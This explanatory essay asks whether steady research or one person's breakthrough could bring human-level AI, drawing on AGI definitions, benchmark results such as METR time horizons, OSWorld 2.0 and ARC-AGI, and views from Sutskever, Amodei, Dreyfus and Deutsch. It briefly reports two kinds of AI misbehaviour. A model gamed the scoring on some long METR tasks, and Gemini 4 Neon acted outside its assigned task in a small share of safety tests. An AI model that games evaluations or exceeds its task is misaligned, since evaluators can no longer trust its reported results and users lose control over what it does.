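# Can cumulative research close the gap to human-level AI, and could one researcher's breakthrough decide it?

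## What would it mean to close the gap, and for one person to be decisive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Much of the disagreement among forecasters about when it will arrive comes from two questions. The first is whether research along present lines will produce AGI, or whether today's methods lack something that only a new idea can supply. The second is whether such an idea would depend on one particular person, or whether someone in the field would eventually find it anyway.

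Both questions predate current AI systems. In June 2009, users of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, argued over them in the comments under *Why safety is not safe* (2009), a post in which the user rwallace held that stagnation threatens civilisation more than new technology does. One commenter dismissed all advance work on making AI safe, because the "bored teenager" who built an AGI in his parents' basement would not have read any of it. Another replied that AGI is a very hard problem and that if anyone solved it, it would be a team of geniuses after years of work. The teenager's defender asked why one clever person with a modern computer and an unorthodox enough idea could not do it.

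The commenter answered with two examples. Linus Torvalds wrote only about two percent of the kernel of Linux, the operating system he started, and a mind ought to be harder to build than an operating system. And while some problems can be solved with a few core insights, as Einstein did in the patent office, others take a collective effort like the Human Genome Project, the international programme that sequenced human DNA. The commenter guessed that AGI was closer to the genome. The teenager's defender replied that a vast effect doesn't need a vast cause, that the big AGI projects had all failed, and that the missing key might be something that "could ultimately fit on a t-shirt". The response was that those projects would also have failed if AGI takes both a deep insight and a huge effort. The argument more or less ended there, with a concession that it might take both.

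None of these examples settles much. Torvalds's two percent measures how much of the code he typed, not whether Linux would exist without him. The genome researchers knew what they were after and roughly how to get it, so their project is a fair model for AGI only if no idea is missing, which was the point in dispute. The failure of the big projects shows that they lacked something, but not whether it was small. The teenager's defence also contains a slip, because if any clever person could do it, then one person is enough, which is nearly the opposite of saying that only one person could.

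### How developers build a leading system

Today's leading systems are built around a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. A neural network has layers of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them (the "weights") determine what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development.

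Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the network predicts what follows a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. This cycle repeats for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. Its "attention" mechanism identifies which other words in a passage matter most for the one the model is processing.

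Pre-training yields a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is not much use as an assistant. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they don't. The reward can depend on people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, on a check of whether the answer is right. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering. These "reasoning systems" solve harder problems and use more compute (calculation) on each one.

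In the last stage, developers turn the model into an AI agent by wrapping it in software that gives it tools: a memory, a web browser and a computer to operate. The agent can then plan, act, look at the result and act again.

Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A teenager working alone may still have the decisive idea, but somebody else will have to pay for the training run, unless the idea is a way to make the run cheap.

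### Scaling, cumulative research and breakthroughs

People improve this recipe in different ways, and often call all of them "breakthroughs". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes today's agents as the result of decades of compounding breakthroughs, but the milestones it lists are of at least three kinds.

Scaling means using more compute, more data and a larger network while keeping the method largely the same. OpenAI's step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the standard example. Both were Transformers of the same general type, but GPT-3 was much larger and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

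Cumulative research is progress through many small contributions, each building on the last. FlashAttention, a more efficient way to move data through a chip's memory during the attention calculation, made training two to four times faster. LoRA let developers adapt very large models on a single machine. Neither gave models a new kind of ability, but dozens of such savings together determine what a laboratory can afford to train.

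A breakthrough, in the strict sense, is a single new idea that makes possible what further refinement of existing methods would not. The Transformer is the usual example, but it qualifies only if refining the older designs would not have achieved the same results, which is a historical claim that needs checking.

Reasoning systems show how hard it can be to classify an advance as cumulative research, scaling or a breakthrough. For a decade, larger training runs produced most of the gains in AI, but since about 2025 more of the gains have come from extra training after the first stage and from letting models work longer on a problem. This change could count as cumulative research because reinforcement learning was an old technique, as scaling because it gave developers a new way to use more compute, or as a breakthrough because models could suddenly do mathematics they had failed at before.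 Anyone who counts it as a breakthrough will conclude that the field produces breakthroughs fairly often, and will worry less if AGI needs another.

### The width of the gap depends on the definition

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society, which has a conference and journal on the subject, added that no test is generally accepted. Several tests have been proposed, but they measure different things.

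Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes. A "Competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Systems of about 2024 were "Emerging", the level below all of these. Even within this one framework, then, the gap was one level or four, depending on which level counts as human-level. Google DeepMind has since proposed a taxonomy of human mental abilities to test against, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), arguing that existing tests miss part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

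*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with a checklist of ten broad abilities taken from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, each worth 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on one ability, storing new long-term memories.

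How much that zero matters depends on how the ten scores are combined. In a plain average, a strong score in one ability makes up for a weak one elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) examines what happens to the total when the formula allows less of this compensation. One such formula, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's one zero makes its total zero. If somebody solved memory storage completely and changed nothing else, the plain average would rise from 57 to 67 percent, with a third of the distance still to go, while the geometric mean would rise from zero to about 61. Whether one idea could close most of the gap or add only ten points therefore depends partly on the choice of formula, which no experiment can settle.

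François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, rejects lists of accomplishments and judges a system by how efficiently it learns a new skill. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 percent on an earlier version of his test, whose puzzles people solve easily. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The versions and entrants differ, so these scores do not establish a trend, but the test no longer seems to support sceptics as strongly as it did in 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, still declines to call a perfect score proof of AGI. Its organisers told Live Science, in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), that closed puzzle worlds do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

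Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used rival definitions of AGI to assess the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The DeepMind ladder, the psychometric checklist and Chollet's criterion did not, and an economic definition gave no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and the verdict under Chollet's criterion may well have changed since. Still, it is hard to dispute that the answer depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones also cites a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though the first would seem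 to leave little labour to automate. The survey predates the systems of 2026, so the dates themselves deserve little weight, but the 69-year gap shows how much a question's wording can affect forecasts.

Some researchers think the gap closed years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. He treats generality as separate from skill, so an early chatbot was general despite being clumsy, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but only at arithmetic. The AI researcher Joscha Bach counters that a truly intelligent system would not need internet-scale data to learn.

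"The full range of intellectual work people can do" is a more demanding standard than most of these. No single well-educated adult meets it, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their score leaves out specialised, economically valuable know-how, so a system could score 100 percent and still advise surgeons badly or be poor at research mathematics. Progress on the hardest work also does not by itself close the gap in more basic abilities, since a system can excel at research mathematics and still fail to remember what happened last week.

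### What "decisive" could mean

The claim that one person's breakthrough could decide the matter can mean at least three things. It can mean that the discoverer is irreplaceable, so the idea would have come much later without them. It can mean that the idea is the last one missing for AGI. Or it can mean that the idea gives its discoverer a lead that others cannot soon close.

Suppose that in 2028 a researcher finds a way for models to keep learning from experience after their main training ends, and that this is the last missing idea for AGI. But two other groups were four months away from finding it, so she was replaceable. She also publishes at once, so every large laboratory has the method and nobody has a lead.

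If, instead, nobody else would have found the method for twenty years but AGI also needed three further ideas, she would be irreplaceable, but her idea would not complete AGI. Her laboratory could also gain a lasting lead even if AGI needed those further ideas and rivals would have found hers within the year. It would have to keep her idea secret and use it to speed up its own research until nobody could catch up.

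Whether AGI needs a new idea at all is also separate from whether progress depends on one person. If "decisive" means being an irreplaceable discoverer, the answers to these two questions can combine in four ways.

| Does AGI need a new idea? | Does the timing hang on one person? | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Laboratories scale and refine present methods until the gap closes. Losing any one researcher costs weeks. |
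| No | Yes | Present methods would get there in twenty years. One researcher sees a shortcut that nobody else would have seen, and it takes five. |
| Yes | No | Refinement stalls. Several groups attack the same obstacle, and one gets past it a few months before the rest. |
| Yes | Yes | Refinement stalls, and it stays stalled until the one person who can see the answer comes along. |

The answers "no" and "yes" don't conflict, because a person can change the date of something that would have happened anyway. The more common mistake is to infer "it will take a genius" from "refinement will not be enough". That inference also requires that few people could find the missing idea, and the limits of current systems provide no evidence for this. The teenager's defender in 2009 never claimed it either. If any clever person with a computer could have the idea, then many people could find it, and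 the particular teenager hardly matters.

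## What do current AI systems still lack?

Researchers who think today's AI is missing something mostly name the same few abilities: continual learning, long-term memory, learning from few examples, reliability, long-range planning and choosing good research questions. Whether AGI needs a new idea depends largely on whether these shortfalls are shrinking as developers scale and refine current methods. Some clearly are, but others have barely shrunk, and some haven't been measured well enough to tell.

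The checklist that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 scores two models released more than two years apart. Each ability is worth ten points, divided among narrower tasks adapted from human tests. People grade the answers, so two graders could reach slightly different totals.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
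| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The 30-point gain came entirely from seven abilities, while storage, retrieval and speed did not improve. Retrieval stayed at four because both models scored zero on avoiding hallucination, the invention of facts. Newer models have overtaken both, so the 57 percent score describes AI in 2025. Nobody appears to have published a full score on the same checklist for the leading models of late 2026.

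### Memory and learning after training

Long-term memory is the ability to store new information and recall it later. Continual learning is the broader ability to keep improving at a task through experience after the main training has ended. Developers normally keep a language model's weights fixed after release, so the model can't carry what it learns in one session into the next unless other software saves it.

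To test storage, Hendrycks and colleagues propose asking a model to recall the plot of a film from last weekend, or to format a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. One of developers' two main workarounds for such requests is a larger context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, has a window of a million tokens (word fragments), according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

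The other workaround is to keep notes. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, used to summarise a session whenever the window filled up, and after several rounds the summaries lost details such as why an earlier fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, the tool keeps detailed notes and the model can search its earlier windows, as @IT reported in *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」発表 Codexのコーディングは前世代からどれだけ進化？* (2026).

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long context windows will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) similarly says models use these workarounds to "fake persistence". This seems too harsh as a complaint about memory, because if a system can reliably find out what happened last week, it matters little whether the answer was in its weights or in a file.

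Notes may be an inadequate form of continual learning for AI systems. Someone who has worked on a large program for a month has a feel for where the bugs will be, but couldn't write most of it down. An evaluator could test for this kind of learning by giving a system a hundred related jobs in sequence and checking whether it did the last ones better than the first. The best-known agent benchmarks start each task afresh, so they can't detect such improvement.

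The remedy may build on existing techniques. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, and give LoRA, introduced in 2021, as an example. A known difficulty is that training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. It is hard to say in advance whether a solution would count as a breakthrough or as good engineering.

### Learning from few examples

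People can often work out a new rule from a few cases. GPT-5 earned two of the four points for induction on the 2025 checklist, and none for adaptation. The adaptation task is a card-sorting test in which the subject has to infer the rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

Models have since improved a great deal at this. Business Standard reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 percent of levels in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but only with an adapter that preserved its reasoning.

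Training a model still takes far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. But if the trained model can learn a new game in a few moves, it can learn from few examples, at least when the learning fits within one session. For skills that take longer, the problem is again continual learning.

### Reliability and METR's time horizons

A reliable system succeeds every time, or nearly every time. The best-known measurements relevant to reliability come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done, and records how long the people took. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which can be very different from how long the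 model runs.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95 percent confidence interval, 104 to 158 days).

At 80 percent reliability the horizons are much shorter. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of roughly 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 4. METR's method assumes that a model's success rate falls along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of task length rises. The curve through Mythos's two points is

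success rate = 1 / (1 + t/16),

where t is the task length in hours. Extending it gives a horizon of about 50 minutes at 95 percent reliability and 10 minutes at 99 percent. Both inputs are rough and the curve may not hold so far out, but this gives an idea of what is behind the complaint of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a graph built on 50 percent success "does not address reliable performance".

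The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at about the same rate, so their ratio has stayed roughly constant. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50 percent horizon has recently grown faster, but this may be noise. Even with a constant ratio, models become more reliable at any given task as both horizons grow. If the trend continues and Mythos's curve is typical, a task that the best model completes half the time will be completed 80 percent of the time by the best model two doublings later, in eight or nine months, and 99 percent of the time in a bit over two years.

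That condition is very uncertain, because the task suite has trouble measuring the newest models. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could only place its horizon between 5 and 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers also judged that the model had gamed the scoring in at least 16 percent of the apparent successes.

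Doubling the time a task takes humans adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 30 minutes were scarcely harder for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Most of the increase in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 fell within that range. The later growth, from 40 minutes to 12 hours, is more impressive because it was outside it.

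A bigger concern is that these results may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI to estimate the horizon on real internal tasks at 80 percent success. He gets about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

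Part of that gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the particular problem might be up to ten times faster. Staff may also give models harder work as they improve, which would keep the internal figure down. But neither point obviously explains a factor of 33, and Naam is probably right that tidy, checkable tasks make the models look more capable than they are.

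Developers of the newest models report other kinds of reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, was right on all five attempts for 62.5 percent of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If its errors were purely random, it would be right about 91 percent of the time on a single attempt. If it always failed the same questions, its single-attempt score would be lower, and the problem would be more a lack of ability than inconsistency.

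Google reports that Neon acted outside its assigned task in 0.09 percent of cases in safety tests. Nobody outside the company has verified that figure, as Mediasat noted in *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026). At that rate, one user would rarely see the problem, but a million tasks would produce about 900 incidents.

### Long-range planning and OSWorld 2.0

Long-range planning means pursuing a goal through many dependent steps and revising the plan when something changes. Short planning puzzles are no longer much of an obstacle for AI systems, but actual office work is harder. GPT-5, for example, got full marks on the checklist's planning task, arranging a trip around flight connections and a meeting with a friend.

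XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, collect receipts from email and a bank site, and find an employee number in an old report. While it works, a new email changes the task, and it can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the evaluators score the final state of the computer, whatever route the agent took. Mostly they use automatic checks, with AI judges contributing about 12 percent of the total score. A task's score s runs from 0 to 1, and there are two ways of combining the scores of N tasks, which *RSIAgent* (2026) writes out:

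- partial score = 100 × (sum of all s) / N
- full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

An agent that missed just one checkpoint on every task would have a partial score of around 96 percent but a full-completion score of zero. In the original tests of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6 percent of tasks with a partial score of 54.8 percent. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0 percent, with a partial score of 49.5 percent. On tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20 and 24 percent. No model shown in that comparison completed any task that takes a person over 163 minutes.

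The agents could generally operate the software, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on correcting mistakes. XLANG Lab concluded that progress would depend less on larger models or longer runs than on agents that could keep track of the whole task and catch their own errors.

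Scores still rose quickly. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 percent, Claude Opus 5 70.2 and GPT-6 Astra 72.6, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*, which does not specify the scoring rule. These are probably partial scores, because a rise from 54.8 to 72.6 in about three months is more plausible than a rise from 20.6. The results may also come from different versions of the test, since *RSIAgent* used an August release and only 82 of the tasks. Agents now seem to complete about three-quarters of the work, but it is unclear how often they finish a whole job, which matters more to an employer.

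Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 covers longer spans by simulating running a business. Google reports that Neon came first with $16,843. The benchmark tests a kind of persistence that office tasks don't, although a simulated business has simpler rules than a real one.

### Choosing research questions

Researchers also need to judge which questions are worth their time, an ability they often call "taste". It is hard to train by reinforcement learning because the reward may be years away and experts disagree about it.

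METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, among other tasks, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Meanwhile, some abilities kept growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

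In an earlier METR experiment, models had to find their own ways to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from the best method that a community of volunteers had found. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of only about 1 and 1.5 percent, with budgets of up to $10,000 a run. The project's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but that many of them were not very original.

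Models can evidently produce competent ideas once somebody has set the problem, but setting it well is a different skill. The result "none judged useful" is only one measurement, with the lowest possible score, so it does not show whether the next generation of models will do better.

### Who thinks a new idea is needed

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He clarified a few days later that more scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important will continue to be missing".

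Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in February 2023, calling the large language model "an off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He thinks that machines need an internal model of the world that lets them predict the results of their actions, and that predicting text will not give them one.

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". He has argued that current models have no good way to update what they know after failing at a problem, so they get stuck where a person would learn something and try again.

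Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that scaled-up versions of current systems would be at least a "key component of the final AGI system" and might be all of it. But he suspected that one or two more big breakthroughs would be needed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he would bet that there is another architecture that improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer did on earlier networks. But a better architecture might only make AGI cheaper, and Altman was not claiming that AGI is impossible without one. OpenAI has already begun to alter the Transformer design. GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work over a problem repeatedly before it answers.

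Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects present methods to close most or all of the gap to human-level AI. He has long held what he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, that compute, data and a few other basic ingredients matter far more than clever techniques. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he suggested that the lack of continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and long context windows could substitute for it.

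In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also sees no clear obstacle. He relies on a November 2026 investigation of Anthropic in which METR observed no bottleneck to further acceleration, although Anthropic had the detailed analysis of bottlenecks redacted.

Sutskever and Amodei both predict that benchmark scores will keep rising. They disagree about whether a system with enough training and a long enough context window will gain a general ability to learn, or only a very large number of particular skills. It is hard to determine which from benchmarks, because developers tend to train on whatever resembles them.

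### Which shortfalls are shrinking

Strictly speaking, a shortfall shrinks with scale if larger models trained by the same method do better. Public scores rarely show this, because each new model also brings new training techniques and better supporting software. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to additions such as code interpreters and automatic checking. The evidence therefore supports a looser distinction between gaps that are closing under present methods, including scaling, and gaps that aren't.

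Current models are quickly getting better at learning a new rule within a session. They are also improving fast in reliability on tasks of a given length and in planning over a few hours, at least where a computer can check the result. They still fail too often for much unsupervised work, and Naam's figures suggest that their performance in real offices is well behind their benchmark results, but none of these shortcomings looks insurmountable.

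The gap in long-term memory is closing in practice as systems use notes and larger context windows. True continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it learns, is the best candidate for a gap that scaling does not narrow. The score for memory storage stayed at zero while the total score doubled, and since then developers have mostly worked around fixed weights. Research taste may be another such gap, but METR's test has no earlier result to compare with.

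A continual learning score that stays at zero is weak evidence that only a new idea could raise it. The score would be zero whether known methods cannot produce continual learning or nobody has yet put enough work into them. Developers have mostly sold models with fixed weights, partly because a model that keeps changing is hard to test and keep safe.

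## Does steady progress show that human-level AI is near?

Some critics think AI could go on for a long time as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, getting better at most things while some ability that AGI needs stays where it was. In their view, current research is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Their argument is roughly this:

1. AGI needs many abilities that current research is steadily improving.
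2. AGI also needs at least one ability that does not improve as those do.
3. Only a new idea can supply the missing ability.
4. Steady progress on the other abilities is no sign that anyone is close to the idea.

Conclusion: current research will not produce AGI on its own, and its steady progress does not show that AGI is near.

This conclusion is weaker than it may sound. It is compatible with AGI arriving soon, because somebody could have the missing idea next month.

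Steady progress is evidence that AGI is near only if such progress would be less likely when AGI is far away. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that present methods lead all the way to AGI. She thinks steady progress is 95 percent likely if they do, and 80 percent likely if an idea is missing. Seeing steady progress should raise her confidence in present methods to only about 54 percent. This is why Sutskever and Amodei can disagree about the same graphs.

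### The first-step fallacy

In a 1960 survey of machine translation, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote that researchers had solved many problems in their first year and mistakenly thought that a working system was close. They had solved the simplest problems first, and the few that remained were very hard.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and later disappointment in other parts of AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960, the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

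The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Each branch brings the climber closer to the moon, but he can't reach it by climbing trees. Dreyfus later called reasoning like Feigenbaum and Feldman's the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel.

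Dreyfus also described three human abilities that he thought digital computers could not reproduce. People can sense which part of a chessboard deserves attention before they analyse any moves, tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and tolerate ambiguity. He thought AI would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do. They now beat the best people at chess and Go, and they translate ordinary prose, a task he had classed as totally intractable. The AI pioneer Seymour Papert (1968) was already mocking him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* for doubting that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong.

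Whether Dreyfus was also wrong about the methods of 1965 depends on the task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 largely by searching through far more positions than earlier programs could, so extending existing methods was enough for chess. Go and translation required a real change of method, to neural networks, but Frank Rosenblatt had already demonstrated a simple neural network in 1958. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) attributes the later success of such networks to huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training techniques. The approach that eventually worked was therefore partly known in Dreyfus's day, and much of the remaining work was in scaling it up.

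Mitchell restated the fallacy for modern AI as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had called Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 first steps towards something more general. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thought common sense was still the obstacle.

Of Mitchell's three examples, few of today's general systems descend from Deep Blue or Watson, whereas GPT-3 was an early member of the family that led to GPT-6 Astra. She was right that calling something a first step doesn't make it one. But a bad inference can still have a true conclusion, and nobody could have told the three cases apart just from the fact that each was an impressive advance in a narrow area.

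### Deutsch and the one missing idea

David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, goes further than Dreyfus and holds that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI at all. Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* summarises his 2012 essay *Creative blocks* as arguing that six decades of research had produced virtually no progress towards AGI.

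Deutsch accepts that AGI is possible. He told Patel, in *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, that a brain and a computer can run the same programs, apart from limits of speed and memory. Researchers lack the right program, and Deutsch thinks they can't write it because they don't understand what it has to do.

Deutsch argues that a human-level AI has to create new explanations. A programmer can specify the correct outputs of a temperature converter in advance, but can't do this for a program meant to explain dark matter, because listing the acceptable explanations would require having already found them. Deutsch concludes that the ability to create explanations is different in kind from everything else that programs do, and that programming it will require a philosophical theory of how minds do it.

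He also thinks the theory may come down to a single idea, although it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. His reason is that humans have the ability and apes don't, even though their DNA differs very little.

Deutsch does not take impressive behaviour as a sign of creativity. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest has to deal with a pattern of trees it has never seen before, and no robot could match it at the time of the Patel interview. Deutsch sees no creativity in this, because the same inherited program would lead another wolf to do the same thing. Telling a scary wolf story around a campfire takes much less sophisticated programming, but he considers it creative.

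The argument about specification is weaker than it looks, because developers only need a way to check an answer, which is often much easier than listing the right answers beforehand. A computer can verify a proof that nobody had thought of, and reinforcement learning already uses such checks as rewards. Deutsch's argument is stronger in physics, where many theories can fit the same data and scientists also have to judge which of them explains anything.

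The argument from DNA has a different problem. If apes already have nine of the ten ingredients of human intelligence, a small genetic change might well supply the tenth, but the tenth would not be enough for a machine that lacked some of the other nine. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the search for a single ingredient. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker, he called intelligence "a gadget", an algorithm that solves certain problems in certain environments and perhaps not in others.

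Deutsch has since accepted a test, although it is hard to see what performance would count if even the wolf's doesn't. Sam Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He puts particular weight on the choice of problem, so the ability he thinks AI lacks is similar to the research taste that METR has found hard to elicit from models.

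### What the argument needs

Steady progress on measured abilities does not show that human-level AI is near if AGI also needs an ability that does not improve as they do. Besides finding a low score on some ability, critics have to show that AGI needs that ability, that other abilities can't substitute for it, and that present methods won't improve it.

The argument fails if the supposedly missing ability improves along with the others, or if a workaround can replace it. For example, searchable notes may make up for a model's inability to store memories in its weights.

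Defenders of present methods reply that performance improves predictably with scale. As developers add compute and data, a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, and METR's time horizons have been doubling about every four months. This is better evidence than translation researchers had in the 1950s, when they had solved a lot of easy problems. METR's tasks are roughly graded by difficulty, and the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete has risen fairly steadily.

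Steady, predictable progress still doesn't refute Dreyfus. A man climbing a tree at a constant speed could plot his height as a straight line and accurately predict how high he would be in a minute, but the graph wouldn't show where the tree ended.

A more direct reply is that critics have repeatedly named limits that language models would not overcome, and later models overcame them without a new general approach to building AI. The ARC-AGI tests are a good way to check this claim because Chollet designed them to measure an ability that models could not gain from more training data.

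### What the ARC-AGI tests require

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, since developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore focused on how efficiently a system learns.

In ARC-AGI-1, released that year, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as simple geometry and the fact that objects persist. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising earlier puzzles should not help. A person needs about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle.

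ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle. The designers also removed tasks that a computer could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The AI system is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not how the game works or what counts as winning, so it has to explore, build a model of the game, infer the goal and plan its moves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also lists memory among the new abilities the games were meant to require.

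The scoring rewards efficiency. For each level a system completes,

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. A system that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1 percent under the formula, though the testers normally stop it at five times the human number. Later levels count for more.

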